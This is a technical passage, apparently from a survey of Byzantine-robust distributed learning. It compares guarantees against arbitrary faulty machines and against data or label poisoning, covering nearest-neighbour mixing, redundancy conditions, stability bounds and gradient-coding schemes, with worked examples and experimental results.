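**Nearest-neighbour mixing**, which Allouah and colleagues proposed in *Fixing by Mixing*, reduces this loss. Before applying its robust rule, the server replaces each reply with the average of the $m-f$ replies nearest to it, counting the reply itself. Each average leaves out only $f$ replies, so it includes at least $m-2f$ honest ones. A corrupted reply can push out an honest one only by being closer to the reply being replaced. The mixed replies therefore vary much less than the originals while staying near the honest average.

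In the earlier example of 20 honest hospitals, nine reply 1 and eleven reply 0, so the plain median is 0, while the average is 0.45. If the server guards against two corrupted hospitals, mixing replaces each 0 with the average of eleven 0s and seven 1s, which is 0.39. It replaces each 1 with the average of nine 1s and nine 0s, which is 0.5. The median of the mixed replies is 0.39, so the nine hospitals that replied 1 now have almost as much influence as they would in the average.

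If the original rule has coefficient $\kappa$, the rule with mixing has

$$\kappa'\le\frac{8f}{m-f}(\kappa+1).$$

This is of order $f/m$, the best possible order, for any rule whose $\kappa$ stays below a fixed constant. The trimmed mean has that order without mixing, though mixing improved its results in experiments.

The constants affect how much corruption the guarantees cover. With one corrupted machine in 100, mixing lowers the geometric median's proven coefficient from 4.1 to 0.41, but with ten it raises it slightly, from 5.1 to 5.4. When $B^2=4$, the mixed geometric median's proven coefficient satisfies $\kappa'B^2<1$ only up to about 0.6% corruption, whereas the theorem rules out guarantees only from 16.7%. Gaucher and colleagues narrow this gap with a rule that pulls distant replies inwards. Its coefficient is at most $3f/(m-2f)$ when fewer than a quarter of the machines are corrupted,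 which extends the guarantee to about 7%.

Speeding up training can reduce robustness. Gaucher and colleagues also analyse an accelerated form of gradient descent that needs far fewer rounds when the loss curves much more sharply in some directions than in others. If the ratio of the sharpest to the flattest curvature is 100, then in the worst case ordinary gradient descent tolerates a corrupted fraction of order 1/100, while the accelerated version tolerates a fraction of order 1/1,000.

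### Experiments with very different machines

In 2023, Allouah and colleagues tested mixing on 17 machines that trained a classifier of handwritten digits, where the ten digits were spread very unevenly across the machines. The researchers corrupted four of the machines and tried five attacks. Without corruption, the classifier reached 98% accuracy. The table gives the best accuracy during training under whichever attack did the most damage.

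| Rule | Alone | After mixing |
|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.2% | 70.1% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 19.5% | 75.2% |
| Trimmed mean | 27.5% | 79.0% |
| Geometric median | 57.9% | 75.3% |

Mixing did not help against every attack. Under one, the geometric median reached 92% alone and 81% after mixing. Bucketing, which averages replies in random groups before applying a robust rule, reached no more than 43% in its worst case with any of the four rules.

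In the later paper, Allouah and colleagues tested the theory on least-squares regression, where a bound with $B=0$ fails. Seven honest machines held one data point each, and three Byzantine machines carried out four kinds of attack. Gradient descent with mixing and the trimmed mean still converged, though the corrupted machines slowed it down. The theory predicts a slowdown by a factor of $1-\kappa B^2$, but it is not known whether every robust method must slow down.

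In a second test, meant to find the breakdown point, ten honest machines each held images of a single digit, and between one and nine corrupted machines sent gradients with the sign reversed. All four robust rules, with mixing, failed to converge once more than a quarter of the machines were corrupted, which would be the theoretical limit for $B^2=2$. However, the experiment shows only that these rules fail against this attack, and a better rule might have tolerated more corrupted machines.

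In a third test, on regression with 20 honest machines, the predicted error rose with the corrupted fraction much as the measured error did. But when more than a quarter of the machines were corrupted, the predicted error exceeded the loss before training, so the bound was no longer useful.

### When exact recovery is possible

Honest machines can hold different data that are all consistent with the same answer. Suppose ten sensors each take a different exact measurement of three unknown quantities, and any three measurements are enough to work out all three quantities. Even if three sensors report false values, the server can recover the quantities exactly.

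Gupta and Vaidya, in *Resilience in Collaborative Optimization* (2020), identified the condition that makes this possible. The honest machines have **2f-redundancy** if every group $S$ of at least $m-2f$ of them has the same best parameters as all of them together:

$$\arg\min_w\sum_{i\in S}F_i(w)=\arg\min_w\sum_{i\in H}F_i(w).$$

When $f$ of $m$ machines are Byzantine, an algorithm can find an exact minimiser of the honest loss if and only if every subset of $m-2f$ honest machines gives the same answer as all the honest machines together. This condition is sufficient because the server can search for a set of $m-f$ machines in which every subset of $m-2f$ gives the same answer as the whole set. At least one such set exists, since the honest machines form one. Any set the server finds contains at least $m-2f$ honest machines, so its answer is the correct one. With ten machines and $f=3$ there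 are only 120 sets to check, but with 100 machines and $f=10$ there are about 17 trillion, so practical algorithms need further assumptions about the losses.

Redundancy requires more than agreement at the best parameter. In the drug example, the honest hospitals have $G=0$, because the data from the two that never prescribe it fit any value equally well. But the data from those two alone cannot determine the drug's effect, so 2f-redundancy fails and a single corrupted hospital can cause an unlimited error.

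If all honest machines draw from the same distribution, their expected losses are identical, so redundancy holds. *Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Federated Local SGD under 2f-Redundancy* (2021) adds that redundancy can also hold when the distributions differ, if the data of any $m-2f$ honest machines are enough to solve the whole problem. *Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Decentralized Optimization under Minimal Redundancy* (2020) proves that exact recovery is possible without a server under redundancy and an additional condition on the losses.

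Measurements contain noise, so different groups of honest machines rarely have exactly the same best parameter. *Approximate Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Distributed Optimization* (2021) therefore relaxes the goal to finding a parameter within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the honest machines' best one. According to *A Survey on Fault-tolerance in Distributed Optimization and Machine Learning* (2021), a deterministic algorithm can achieve an error on the scale of $\varepsilon$ if and only if the best parameters of the honest groups differ on that same scale.

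### Which hospitals pay for robustness

Malkani's study from November 2026 covers three medical datasets with four or six participants each. In the dataset of skin lesion images from six centres, the centre with the unusual updates was also the largest, with 53% of the images. The median gave it 48% of the influence it would have had if all centres counted equally, and the geometric median gave it 43%. When every centre was honest, accuracy averaged over lesion types fell from 49.6% with plain averaging to about 44% with either rule. However, the geometric median raised accuracy on the smallest centre's images from 77% to 91%.

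Robust rules therefore penalise unusual data, which doesn't have to come from small hospitals. But they don't always reduce accuracy. On the heart data, the median did better than plain averaging, both overall and at the worst-served hospital. Centred clipping, which limits how far any one reply can pull the result, barely reduced performance on any of the three datasets when all hospitals were honest. Krum did badly. On breast cancer data from six regions, it favoured the region with the fewest patients, and its score for ranking patients by survival fell from 82 to 69.

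If hospitals are weighted by their number of records to restore the largest centre's influence, a weighted median always returns the reply of a hospital that holds more than half of the total weight. On the skin images, accuracy at the second-largest centre was 43% with the weighted median, compared with 74% with weighted averaging. When the largest centre attacked, overall accuracy fell to about 12%, close to guessing.

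When a large hospital attacks, training also loses that hospital's honest data. To separate this loss from the harm done by the attack itself, Malkani repeated each run without the attacking hospital. When Cleveland, which held 41% of the heart records, attacked a server that used the median, almost all of the 19-percentage-point drop came from the missing data. The median had blocked the attack, but without this comparison it would have appeared to fail.

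Overall accuracy can also hide harm to one hospital. On the heart data, an attacker that stayed within the normal spread of honest updates lowered accuracy at the worst-served honest hospital by 9.5 points when updates were combined using the median, but hardly at all when they were simply averaged. Malkani used simple linear models and small test sets, so the exact figures may not carry over to larger systems.

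If patients differ enough between hospitals, no single model suits every hospital, even when all the machines are honest. In *Byzantine-Robust Federated Representation Learning*, Toso, Anderson and colleagues (2026) therefore let each machine keep its own final layer. The server robustly combines only the updates to the earlier layers, which turn raw data into features. They prove an error bound in which differences between the machines' models cause no permanent error. The remaining errors shrink with more rounds of training or more data on each machine. This approach suits hospitals that can use the same features but need to draw different conclusions from them.

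## Whether poisoned data allow stronger guarantees than arbitrary replies

In **data poisoning**, a machine follows the protocol, but some or all of its local data are false. For example, a hospital whose staff have mislabelled many scans may still run the training program correctly, so it sends the correct gradient of a loss computed from the wrong labels. A guarantee against Byzantine machines covers this hospital, but it also covers behaviour that data poisoning rules out, such as choosing a reply after reading everyone else's. If this narrower model allowed better guarantees, a server that faces only bad data would lose accuracy by defending against arbitrary replies.

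### What false data can and cannot do

A machine is **fully poisoned** if all $n$ of its data points may be false. It is **partly poisoned** if at most $b$ may be false, though the server does not know which. In **label poisoning**, the inputs are genuine and only the answers attached to them are false. Peng and colleagues give the example of a university's secure email system. Hackers with ordinary accounts cannot change the software, but they can mark spam as legitimate and so mislead a filter that learns from users' reports.

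In mean estimation, false data give an adversary less freedom than arbitrary replies. With the loss $\|w-z\|^2$, machine $i$ sends the gradient $2(w-\bar z_i)$, where $\bar z_i$ is the average of its data. The adversary can choose data with any average, so a fully poisoned machine can send any vector in the first round. After that, the data determine its replies, whereas a Byzantine machine can send any vector in every round. If the server moves $w$ by $v$, the poisoned machine's reply must change by $2v$.

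Poisoned data face a second restriction with many classifiers, because the gradients of their loss have limited length. If no data point can produce a gradient longer than $C$, no poisoned dataset can either. A Byzantine machine is not bound by this limit either and can send a longer vector.

A Byzantine machine can always imitate a poisoned one, so every guarantee against Byzantine machines also holds against poisoned machines, and any limit proved for poisoned machines also applies to Byzantine ones. The proof that no estimator works when half the machines are corrupted also covers poisoning, because its bad machines only have to follow the protocol on invented data. Switching to the poisoning model therefore does not raise the breakdown point in general.

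### The objection that the Byzantine model is too pessimistic

Critics argue that truly arbitrary behaviour hardly ever occurs. A real machine has limited local information, whereas the usual Byzantine adversary knows every honest reply. *Back to the Drawing Board*, which questioned the large corrupted fractions in published attacks, makes this case, as do other works. Another objection is that robust rules can ignore honest machines with unusual data. In *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning*, Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024) ask whether a defence against Byzantine machines is "an overkill" if the real threat is poisoned data.

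Poisoning data is arguably a more practical attack than sending arbitrary replies. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, point out that a poisoner can hand over its whole dataset and prove that it did every calculation correctly. Where there is no agreed truth, as in deciding which posts are abusive, it can also claim that the data reflect its honest opinion. Poisoning also works when users send their data to a trusted company that does all the training itself. Fake accounts could supply the poisoned data, and Facebook reported removing about six billion of them in 2019.

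This reply shows that poisoning matters, but not that it is as harmful as arbitrary replies. Four theoretical results are relevant to that comparison, but they measure harm in different ways.

### Turning false gradients into false data

The 2022 paper studies personalised federated learning, in which each machine keeps its own model $w_i$ and all machines share a global model $w$. Training minimises

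$$\sum_{i=1}^{m} L_i(w_i) + c\sum_{i=1}^{m}\|w-w_i\|^2,$$

where $L_i$ is the total loss on machine $i$'s data and $c$ sets how strongly the penalty pulls the models together. As $c$ grows, the system approaches ordinary training with one shared model. In each round, machine $i$ improves $w_i$ and sends the server the gradient of its penalty, $2c(w-w_i)$. The server adds up these replies and updates $w$.

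An attacker who can send any gradient wants to bring the global model to a target $w^\dagger$. Farhadkhani and colleagues prove that if the attack succeeds with gradients that converge, then a poisoned dataset can bring the model as close to $w^\dagger$ as the attacker likes. The converse also holds.

1. Let $g$ be the limit of the false replies. A machine whose own model stayed at $w^\dagger - g/(2c)$ would send exactly $g$ when the global model is at $w^\dagger$. The attacker can therefore replace its changing replies with one fixed false model.
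2. The attacker invents data that fit this false model and supplies so much of it that the system learns the model.

Suppose nine honest machines have plenty of data and their local models are all at 0, while an attacker controls a tenth machine and wants the global model to be 1. With the squared penalty, the global model is the average of the ten local models, so the attacker needs a local model of 10 and supplies data whose best fit is 10.

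The second step relies on a property the paper calls local PAC* learning. Any machine that supplies enough honest data must, with high probability, get back its own preferred model to any desired accuracy, whatever data the others supply. This property gives honest users a reason to take part, but the attacker exploits it by labelling data as if it honestly preferred the false model. The theorem also requires convex losses and a constant step size.

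Linear and logistic regression meet these conditions, but deep neural networks generally do not. Exchanging two neurons changes a network's parameters but not the function it computes, so no single set of parameters is best. The argument can still apply to the last layer of a network if the earlier layers are fixed. The attacker then has to produce inputs that those layers map to particular vectors, which may require a generative model.

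In linear regression, an attacker needs only one false data point, but its input must grow in proportion to $m$ and its label in proportion to $m^2$, so a simple outlier check could catch it. The attacker can avoid such extreme values by supplying on the order of $m^2$ points of ordinary size.

In an experiment on handwritten digits, Farhadkhani and colleagues trained a classifier on ten honest machines with 6,000 images each. An eleventh machine was programmed to make the model read every 0 as a 1, every 1 as a 2, and so on. It calculated the sum of the other machines' gradients from the server's last step, then sent the gradient that would bring the model to this target if that sum stayed about the same. The attack succeeded. A poisoned dataset of only 2,000 artificial images was also effective against the 60,000 honest ones.

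The gradient attack failed when the penalty was $c\|w-w_i\|$ instead of its square. A machine's reply then has length at most $c$, however far its local model is from the global one, and for fixed local models the best global model is their geometric median. The theorem also covers this penalty, so the protection against false gradients here also protects against false data. An equivalence between two attacks therefore does not mean that either can do much harm.

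The equivalence also carries known limits for Byzantine machines over to poisoned ones. Let $D$ be the largest distance between two honest machines' preferred models. No algorithm can guarantee that the global model lies within $CD$ of the honest average, up to an arbitrarily small error, if

$$C < \frac{f}{m-f}.$$

With two poisoned machines out of ten, the smallest possible $C$ is 0.25, by the same argument as for the lower bound on $\kappa$. If eight machines favour 0 and two favour 1, the server must answer 0 because the two may be poisoned. But the poisoned machines may instead both be among the eight, and then the honest average is 2/8, with $D=1$.

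### The same error on the training data

The equivalence theorem is about a server that adds up all replies, but most of the theory deals with robust aggregation rules. For these rules, the 2024 paper compares the best achievable training error under the two corruption models. The result depends on three properties of the honest machines.

- $\zeta^2$ limits the variance of the gradients between machines. It is the constant $G^2$ of gradient dissimilarity in the case $B=0$.
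- $\sigma^2$ limits the variance of the gradients of single data points within one machine.
- $\mu$ measures how steep the honest loss $F_H$ is away from its minimum $F_H^*$. It satisfies $\|\nabla F_H(w)\|^2 \ge 2\mu\,(F_H(w)-F_H^*)$ for every $w$, a condition that some non-convex losses also meet.

Farhadkhani and colleagues prove that when $f$ machines are fully poisoned, every algorithm based on gradients has, on some problems, an excess loss of at least order

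$$\frac{f}{m}\cdot\frac{\zeta^2}{\mu}.$$

The proof uses the same pair of scenarios as the earlier bound for $B=0$, in which the corrupted machines were in effect poisoned.

They then prove that training with momentum and the trimmed mean achieves an error of the same order even when the $f$ machines are Byzantine, provided that $m$ exceeds $2f$ by a fixed proportion. Assuming that these machines only have poisoned data therefore cannot improve the order of this guarantee.

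The number of rounds needed is also similar. To come within $\varepsilon$ of the unavoidable error, an algorithm facing poisoned machines needs at least order

$$\frac{1+f}{m}\cdot\frac{\sigma^2}{\mu\varepsilon} + \frac{L}{\mu}\log\frac{Q_0}{\varepsilon}$$

rounds, where $L$ limits how quickly the gradients change and $Q_0$ is the excess loss at the start. With 100 machines, ten poisoned ones make the noise term 11 times larger than it would be with none. The bound for Byzantine machines differs only by an extra factor $L/\mu$ in the noise term. The two bounds agree when $L/\mu$ is a moderate constant, but for a loss that is much steeper in some directions than in others the gap is open. Farhadkhani and colleagues conjecture that the factor is unavoidable for the class of losses they study.

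The lower bound on error with poisoned machines and the upper bound with Byzantine machines have the same order, but their values can be far apart. With 100 machines, ten of them bad, the proof for poisoned machines shows that an error of about $0.03\,\zeta^2/\mu$ is unavoidable, while the guarantee against Byzantine machines allows an error of up to about $3.8\,\zeta^2/\mu$. The result rules out a guarantee of better order under poisoning, but the gap between the bounds means Byzantine machines could still do many times more damage than poisoned ones.

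**Partly poisoned machines** add a second term. If $f$ machines are fully poisoned and up to $b$ of the $n$ data points on each of the others are false, the best achievable excess loss is of order

$$\frac{f}{m}\cdot\frac{\zeta^2}{\mu} + \frac{b}{n}\cdot\frac{\sigma^2}{\mu}.$$

In the proof that the new term is unavoidable, every machine has a copy of the same dataset, so extra machines add no information. The task is then the same as for one machine that cannot tell which $b$ of its points are false. To achieve this order of error, each machine computes a gradient for every data point and sends the trimmed mean of these gradients, and the server takes the trimmed mean of the replies. This works even if the $f$ fully corrupted machines are Byzantine.

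Concentrating a given share of false data on a few machines can do more or less harm than spreading it over all of them, depending on $\zeta$ and $\sigma$. It does more harm when honest machines differ so much that $\zeta$ exceeds $\sigma$, which Farhadkhani and colleagues expect is usually the case in practice. If all honest data come from one distribution, however, $\zeta^2$ is only about $\sigma^2/n$, because each machine averages $n$ points. Spreading the false data then makes the excess loss about $n$ times as large as concentrating it would, and the distance from the right answer about $\sqrt n$ times as large. The same factor of $\sqrt n$ separates corrupted samples from corrupted machines in mean estimation.

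All of this concerns attackers who want to maximize the overall loss. Farhadkhani and colleagues leave open how the two corruption models compare when an attacker instead wants the trained model to fail only on certain inputs.

### A gap on new data

A model that fits the honest machines' records may still do badly on new patients. The **generalisation error** is the difference between the expected loss on new data and the loss on the training data. Several experiments had found lower test accuracy under Byzantine attacks than under data poisoning, but nobody knew whether Byzantine attacks are inherently stronger or researchers had simply designed weaker poisoning attacks. *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues, 2026) proves that the difference is inherent, at least for one important rule when a third or more of the machines are bad.

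They measure it through **uniform stability**. Let $S$ be the data of all honest machines, let $S'$ be the same data with one data point replaced, and let $w(S)$ and $w(S')$ be the models that result from training on each. Training is $\varepsilon$-uniformly stable if, for every such pair,

$$\sup_z\; \mathbb{E}\left[\ell(w(S);z)-\ell(w(S');z)\right] \le \varepsilon,$$

where the supremum is over all possible test points $z$. The generalisation error is then at most $\varepsilon$ on average. A model that hardly changes when one patient's record changes cannot have relied much on the peculiarities of that record.

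Suppose the loss is convex, its gradients have length at most $C$, and training takes $T$ steps of size $\eta$. With plain averaging and no bad machines, $\varepsilon$ is at most $2\eta C^2T/(mn)$. Each data point has weight $1/(mn)$ in the average, so replacing one changes each step very little.

Boudou and colleagues analyse a rule called SMEA, which examines every set of $m-f$ replies, picks the set whose replies vary least in their most variable direction, and returns that set's average. When the replies are single numbers, this is the set with the smallest variance. SMEA's $(f,\kappa)$-robustness coefficient is of the best possible order if the corrupted fraction stays clearly below one half, but choosing a set makes the rule sensitive to small changes.

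Suppose there are three machines, one of them poisoned, and the loss is $zw$, where each data point $z$ is between −1 and 1. Each machine's gradient is then the average of its data. The machines reply with 0, −1 and 0.99. SMEA averages the closest pair, 0 and 0.99, and returns 0.495. If one of the 100 data points on the first machine, which is honest, changes from 0 to −1, that machine's reply becomes −0.01. The closest pair is then −0.01 and −1, and SMEA returns −0.505. This change to one honest data point reverses the direction of training in every round.

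In general, one changed data point can make SMEA swap up to $f$ of the machines it keeps. Boudou and colleagues use this to bound how far two training runs can drift apart when the bad machines are only poisoned. For the machines that SMEA keeps in both runs, a gradient step on a smooth convex loss does not push the two models further apart, and this is true of poisoned machines as well because they too send gradients of such a loss. The swapped machines can add a difference of at most $2\eta C f/(m-f)$ per round, because none of their gradients is longer than $C$. Adding the effect of the changed data point itself gives

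$$\varepsilon \le 2\eta C^2T\left(\frac{f}{m-f}+\frac{1}{(m-f)n}\right),$$

and a construction like the one with three machines shows that no better order is possible for SMEA. Even this bound is much worse than the one without corruption. With 10,000 points on each of 100 machines, allowing for a single poisoned machine makes it about 10,000 times larger.

### How Byzantine machines widen the gap

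Neither part of that argument works for Byzantine machines, which can send replies of any length and react to what honest machines send. An example with 15 machines, five of them Byzantine, shows how an attacker can use both abilities.

The loss is again $zw$, with $z$ between $-C$ and $C$. Of the ten honest machines, five send $C$ and five send $-C$, so the honest average is 0 and the honest variance is $C^2$. The five Byzantine machines all send $2C$, twice the maximum length of a real gradient. Together with the five honest machines that send $C$, they form a set of ten with a variance of only $C^2/4$. SMEA picks this set, discards every honest machine that sent $-C$, and returns $1.5C$.

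Now somebody changes one honest data point from $C$ to 0. The Byzantine machines detect the slightly different reply and switch to an enormous number. SMEA discards their replies and averages the ten honest ones, which gives a value close to 0, so the two runs drift apart by about $1.5\eta C$ per round. If the Byzantine machines switched to $-2C$ instead, SMEA would return $-1.5C$ and the drift would double to $3\eta C$. With five poisoned machines, the bound above allows only about $\eta C$ per round when $n$ is large. The poisoned datasets are fixed before training, so these machines cannot send replies larger than $C$ or switch strategy in response to the changed data point.

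For any $f$ from $m/3$ up to $m/2$, Boudou and colleagues prove that Byzantine machines can make the stability of SMEA worse by at least order $\sqrt{f/(m-2f)}$, in place of $f/(m-f)$. They also construct data for which the generalisation error is exactly proportional to the instability. On these data, Byzantine machines cause a larger generalisation error than any poisoning attack can, by a factor of at least order

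$$\frac{m-f}{\sqrt{f(m-2f)}}.$$

The table gives the values for 15 machines, ignoring constants.

| Bad machines | Poisoned: $f/(m-f)$ | Byzantine: $\sqrt{f/(m-2f)}$ | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 2.0 |
| 6 | 0.67 | 1.41 | 2.1 |
| 7 | 0.88 | 2.65 | 3.0 |

The ratio is smallest at $f=m/3$, where it equals 2, and near one half it grows in proportion to $\sqrt m$.

A small numerical experiment agrees with the theory. It used 15 machines with one data point each, five steps of training, and between one and seven bad machines. Under poisoning, the measured generalisation error nearly matched the theoretical bound. The Byzantine attack caused a clearly larger error for every number of bad machines. The researchers built the data to be as unfavourable as possible, so the experiment gives little indication of how large the gap between the two attacks is for real hospitals or phones.

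The theory is incomplete when fewer than a third of the machines are bad. The five Byzantine machines in the example could make up a set of $m-f$ replies with one honest group and exclude the other. Below $m/3$ this is impossible, because any set of $m-f$ replies that contains all the bad ones must also include honest replies from both groups. The Byzantine machines then have to send more moderate values, or SMEA will discard them. The best proven lower bound in this range is of order $f/(m-2f)$, which is within a constant factor of the value for poisoning. For ten bad machines in 100, it is 0.125, compared with 0.111 for poisoning, while the upper bound for Byzantine machines is of order 0.33. Boudou and colleagues conjecture that the lower bound is the right order. If so, below one third, Byzantine machines would be worse than poisoned ones only by a constant factor.

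The lower bounds are specific to SMEA, since the attacks exploit how it selects replies. The upper bound for Byzantine machines holds for any $(f,\kappa)$-robust rule, with $\sqrt\kappa$ in place of $f/(m-f)$. For non-convex losses, the proven bounds differ in the same way, but there are no matching lower bounds to show that the difference is real.

### When the plain average is the better choice

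Label poisoning restricts the adversary enough that the plain average can become a reasonable rule. Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*, show this for softmax regression, a standard linear classifier. For an input $a$, the gradient for class $k$ is $a$ times a multiplier, which is the model's probability for class $k$, minus 1 if $k$ is the labelled class. A false label changes the multiplier but keeps it between −1 and 1, and the whole gradient has length at most $2\|a\|$ whatever the label is.

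Two distances determine which rule has the better guarantee. Let $\xi$ be the largest distance between one honest machine's gradient and the honest average, and let $A$ be the largest distance between a poisoned machine's gradient and the honest average. If $\bar x_P$ and $\bar x_H$ are the averages of the poisoned and the honest replies, the average of all replies is off by

$$\alpha\,\|\bar x_P-\bar x_H\| \le \alpha A.$$

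A robust rule avoids any dependence on $A$, but its error grows with the differences between honest machines. Peng and colleagues bound it by $\rho\,\xi$ and prove that no rule can have a coefficient $\rho$ below $\alpha/(1-2\alpha)$ when at most a third of the machines are bad. After long training, the bounds on the squared gradient are of order $\alpha^2A^2$ for the plain average and $\rho^2\xi^2$ for a robust rule. No algorithm that treats all machines alike can guarantee less than order

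$$\alpha^2\min(A^2,\xi^2).$$

The plain average therefore has the best possible order whenever $A$ is at most of the same order as $\xi$. This happens in softmax regression if each honest machine holds examples of a single class that no other honest machine holds, and the inputs on all machines are of similar size. Honest gradients then differ from one another about as much as false labels could make them differ. The table gives the bounds for this case and their values for two corrupted fractions, with $\xi=1$ and constants ignored. The FABA rule repeatedly drops the reply furthest from the average of those that remain.

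| Rule | Bound on the squared gradient | $\alpha=0.1$ | $\alpha=0.3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | $\alpha^2\xi^2/(1-2\alpha)^2$ | 0.016 | 0.56 |
| Centred clipping | $\alpha\xi^2$ | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| FABA | $\alpha^2\xi^2/(1-3\alpha)^2$ | 0.020 | 9.0 |
| Plain average | $\alpha^2\xi^2$ | 0.010 | 0.09 |
| Lower limit for any rule | $\alpha^2\xi^2$ | 0.010 | 0.09 |

The entry for the trimmed mean leaves out a factor of $\min(d, m-f)$ that appears in its proven coefficient. More importantly, the figures for the robust rules are upper bounds, and a rule can do better than its bound, so the table alone does not prove that the plain average is more accurate.

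The plain average's error bound also holds for any $\alpha$ below 1 in this setting, so it has no breakdown point at one half. This is consistent with the earlier impossibility proof, which requires false replies that can be arbitrarily far from the truth. When $A$ is bounded, so is the error, though a model trained mostly on false labels may still be useless.

### Experiments with false labels

Peng and colleagues ran experiments with ten machines, one of them poisoned. They trained a linear classifier and a small neural network on MNIST's handwritten digits, and a larger network on CIFAR10's photographs, which fall into ten categories. In one attack, the poisoned machine replaced each label $y$ with $9-y$. In the other, it relabelled each of its examples in every round with the class that the current model gave the lowest probability.

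When each machine held only one class, both attacks lowered the accuracy of every rule, but the plain average did best on both datasets and was still generally the best with two or three poisoned machines. When the researchers instead divided the data evenly at random, the robust rules on the linear classifier stayed close to the accuracy without an attack, and the plain average was visibly worse. Yin and colleagues had found the same with false labels in 2018. With an even division, $\xi$ is small because honest machines hold similar data, but false labels still produce a large $A$.

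Another test varied the division of the data and the share of labels that the poisoned machine flipped. The table gives the small neural network's accuracy on MNIST in per cent. LFighter, a defence designed for false labels, sorts the gradients into two clusters and discards the smaller and denser one.

| Division of data | Labels flipped | Average | Centred clipping | FABA | LFighter | Trimmed mean |
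|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly even | all | 94.2 | 93.8 | 94.2 | 94.4 | 93.7 |
| Uneven | all | 83.3 | 83.1 | 94.3 | 94.5 | 80.5 |
| Very uneven | none | 94.6 | 91.6 | 86.8 | 86.8 | 80.1 |
| Very uneven | 40% | 94.2 | 91.4 | 86.3 | 86.3 | 78.6 |
| Very uneven | all | 85.1 | 82.8 | 77.3 | 81.6 | 72.6 |

With a very uneven division, the plain average was ahead even when no labels were false. Flipping all the labels then lowered its accuracy by 9.5 percentage points, about the same drop as FABA's and a larger one than the remaining rules had. Its advantage in these rows therefore came from keeping the honest machines' unusual data, not from resisting the false labels better. With a moderately uneven division, FABA and LFighter beat it by about 11 points. Uneven data alone therefore do not make averaging the right choice, and an operator would need some idea of how $A$ compares with $\xi$.

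### Reconciling the four results

The 2022 equivalence is compatible with the gap that Boudou and colleagues found because the two results describe different harms. The equivalence concerns where an attacker can eventually move the global model. It covers only attacks whose replies converge, so reacting gives the attacker no lasting advantage, and it lets the attacker invent as much data as it needs. The gap concerns how much the model depends on a single honest record, and the Byzantine attack that creates it works by reacting to that record. The gap also relies on a bound on the length of real gradients, which the squared penalty in the 2022 paper does not provide.

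The 2024 comparison concerns how well the server can estimate the direction of each step. False data can mislead the server about as badly as arbitrary replies can, and the analysis never uses the fact that a poisoned machine sends real gradients. The main version of the result also assumes that honest machines draw new data in every round. The model then has no fixed training set to depend on too closely, so the gap on new data does not arise. Hospitals that train on the same records throughout are closer to the setting of Boudou and colleagues.

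The limits for label poisoning and for full poisoning are about the same size in the scenario behind them, although one contains $\alpha^2\xi^2$ and the other $\alpha\zeta^2$. Here $\xi$ is the largest difference between an honest machine and the average, while $\zeta^2$ is an average of squared differences. In that scenario, about a share $\alpha$ of the honest machines lies a distance $D$ from the rest. Then $\xi$ is close to $D$ and $\zeta^2$ is close to $\alpha D^2$, so for small $\alpha$ both expressions are about $\alpha^2D^2$. The two papers therefore give about the same unavoidable error, but they differ on whether the plain average can achieve it. It sometimes can when only the labels are false, but in a regression with fully poisoned data, a single machine whose records contain the value one billion is enough to ruin it.

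A server can therefore benefit from the weaker corruption model, but only if there is reason to believe that the bad machines follow it. Using the plain average requires evidence that the inputs are genuine and only the labels may be corrupted. Relying on the better stability under poisoning requires evidence that every machine computed its gradients from data it had fixed in advance, which cryptographic proofs of computation could in principle enforce.

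## Checking machines so that a weaker assumption holds

A designer can limit the kinds of corruption an estimator must tolerate by having the server check the machines' calculations. If the server detects a false calculation, it can discard the reply, which then does no more harm than a missing one. To check calculations, the server can give the same work to several machines, recompute a random sample of it, or require a cryptographic proof with each reply. These methods don't check the data, so a machine that calculates correctly from false data can pass all of them.

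### Enough copies to survive silence

Suppose the server needs the exact sum of the gradients on all the data, and up to $f$ machines may send nothing. If only $f$ machines hold some piece of the data, all of them may fail to respond, and the server can't recover the gradient on that piece. Every piece therefore needs at least $f+1$ copies. That many are enough, because at least one machine holding each piece always responds. *Gradient Coding* (Tandon, Lei and colleagues, 2017) proves this bound and shows how to reach it with each machine sending only one vector.

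Take three machines and $f=1$. Split the data into three pieces with gradients $g_1$, $g_2$ and $g_3$, and give each machine two of them. The obvious plan is for each machine to send a sum, but the right sums depend on which machine falls silent, and nobody knows that in advance. Gradient coding uses fixed combinations that work in every case:

$$r_1 = \tfrac12 g_1 + g_2, \qquad r_2 = g_2 - g_3, \qquad r_3 = \tfrac12 g_1 + g_3.$$

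Any two of these replies give the total, since

$$2r_1 - r_2 \;=\; r_1 + r_3 \;=\; r_2 + 2r_3 \;=\; g_1+g_2+g_3.$$

If the gradients are 2, 3 and 4, the machines reply with 4, −1 and 5, and the server can recover the sum, 9, from any two replies. This takes six gradient calculations instead of three, but the server never loses a slow machine's data, so it avoids the bias that arises when that data is unusual.

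The bound of $f+1$ covers the worst case, in which the silent machines are exactly the ones that share a piece. Wang, Liu and Shroff (2019), in *Fundamental Limits of Approximate Gradient Coding*, assume instead that the silent machines are a random selection. The number of copies then only has to grow like

$$\frac{\log m}{\log(m/f)},$$

which for 100 machines, ten of them silent, is 2 instead of 11. The formula describes very large systems, however. With exactly 100 machines, two copies still leave some piece missing in 39% of rounds, and four copies do so in about 0.1%. The server can repeat a failed round, but this doesn't help if the same machines are slow every time. Tandon and colleagues saw exactly that on cheap rented machines, where the slow ones stayed slow for hours.

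### More copies to outvote lies

This scheme fails if even one reply is false. If the third machine sends 8 instead of 5, the three pairs of replies give 9, 12 and 15. The server can detect the disagreement, but any one of the three machines could have caused it.

*DRACO* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2018) proves that exact recovery takes $2f+1$ copies of every piece when $f$ machines may lie. Suppose some piece has only $2f$ copies, and its gradient is either $g$ or $g'$. If it is $g$, $f$ of the machines that hold the piece can act as if it were $g'$. If it is $g'$, the other $f$ can act as if it were $g$. Machines without the piece send the same replies in both cases, so the server cannot tell the cases apart and must return the wrong sum in one of them. With $2f+1$ copies, at least $f+1$ of the machines that hold the piece are honest, and they outvote the rest.

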